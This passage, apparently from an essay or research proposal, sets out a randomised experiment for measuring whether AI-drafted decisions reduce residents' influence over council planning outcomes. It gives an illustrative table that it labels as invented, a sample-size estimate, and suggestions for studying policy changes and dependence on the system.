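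Random assignment can help here, as it does in the persuasion trials. Researchers could take real applications that the office has already decided and prepare three versions of each file: one without objections, one with an objection that raises a valid point, and one with an objection that doesn't. They would randomly assign the versions to planning officers, some of whom would work as they used to and others with an AI system that drafts the decision. Since the cases are closed, the study would affect no real applicant. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

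| Objection in the file | Refused, officers alone | Refused, officers with AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One with a valid point | 40% | 18% |
| One without a valid point | 12% | 12% |

A valid objection raises the refusal rate by 30 percentage points when officers work alone and by 8 when AI writes the draft. The 22-point difference is an estimate of how much influence residents with a good case lose when officers use AI drafts. The last row matters because an office that gave in to every complaint would be responsive but badly run. If AI had made officers more responsive to valid objections, the same design would show that too.

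Researchers would need about 500 decisions for each of the four combinations in this calculation, or 2,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30 points to 20. They would need somewhat more to allow for officers who are consistently strict or lenient. This is a small sample compared with those in the persuasion trials, but planning officers are much harder to recruit than members of a paid panel.

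Objections are only one form of influence. People in control can also reset their goals, in Chin and colleagues' terms. A fuller study would record what happens when a newly elected council changes its policy, for example by giving more weight to affordable housing. Suppose decisions used to follow a new policy within three months and now take two years because nobody knows how to adjust the system. Voters would have lost influence even if the office answered every letter. Researchers could also switch the AI off for a week to see whether the remaining staff can still do the work, since a council that can't do without a system has little power to reject its decisions.

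An experiment with closed cases would still test only one office's procedures, and officers may read more carefully when they know that researchers are watching. To find out whether influence is falling across a country, researchers would have to follow live decisions in many offices for years, before and after each adopts AI. The UK AI Security Institute's Societal Resilience team would be a suitable partner because it concentrates on sectors where people may encounter AI without being able to control it or consent to it. British councils already publish planning applications, comments and decisions, which would provide much of the data. These files don't reliably show whether AI summarised the comments or drafted the decision, so councils would have to start recording that.
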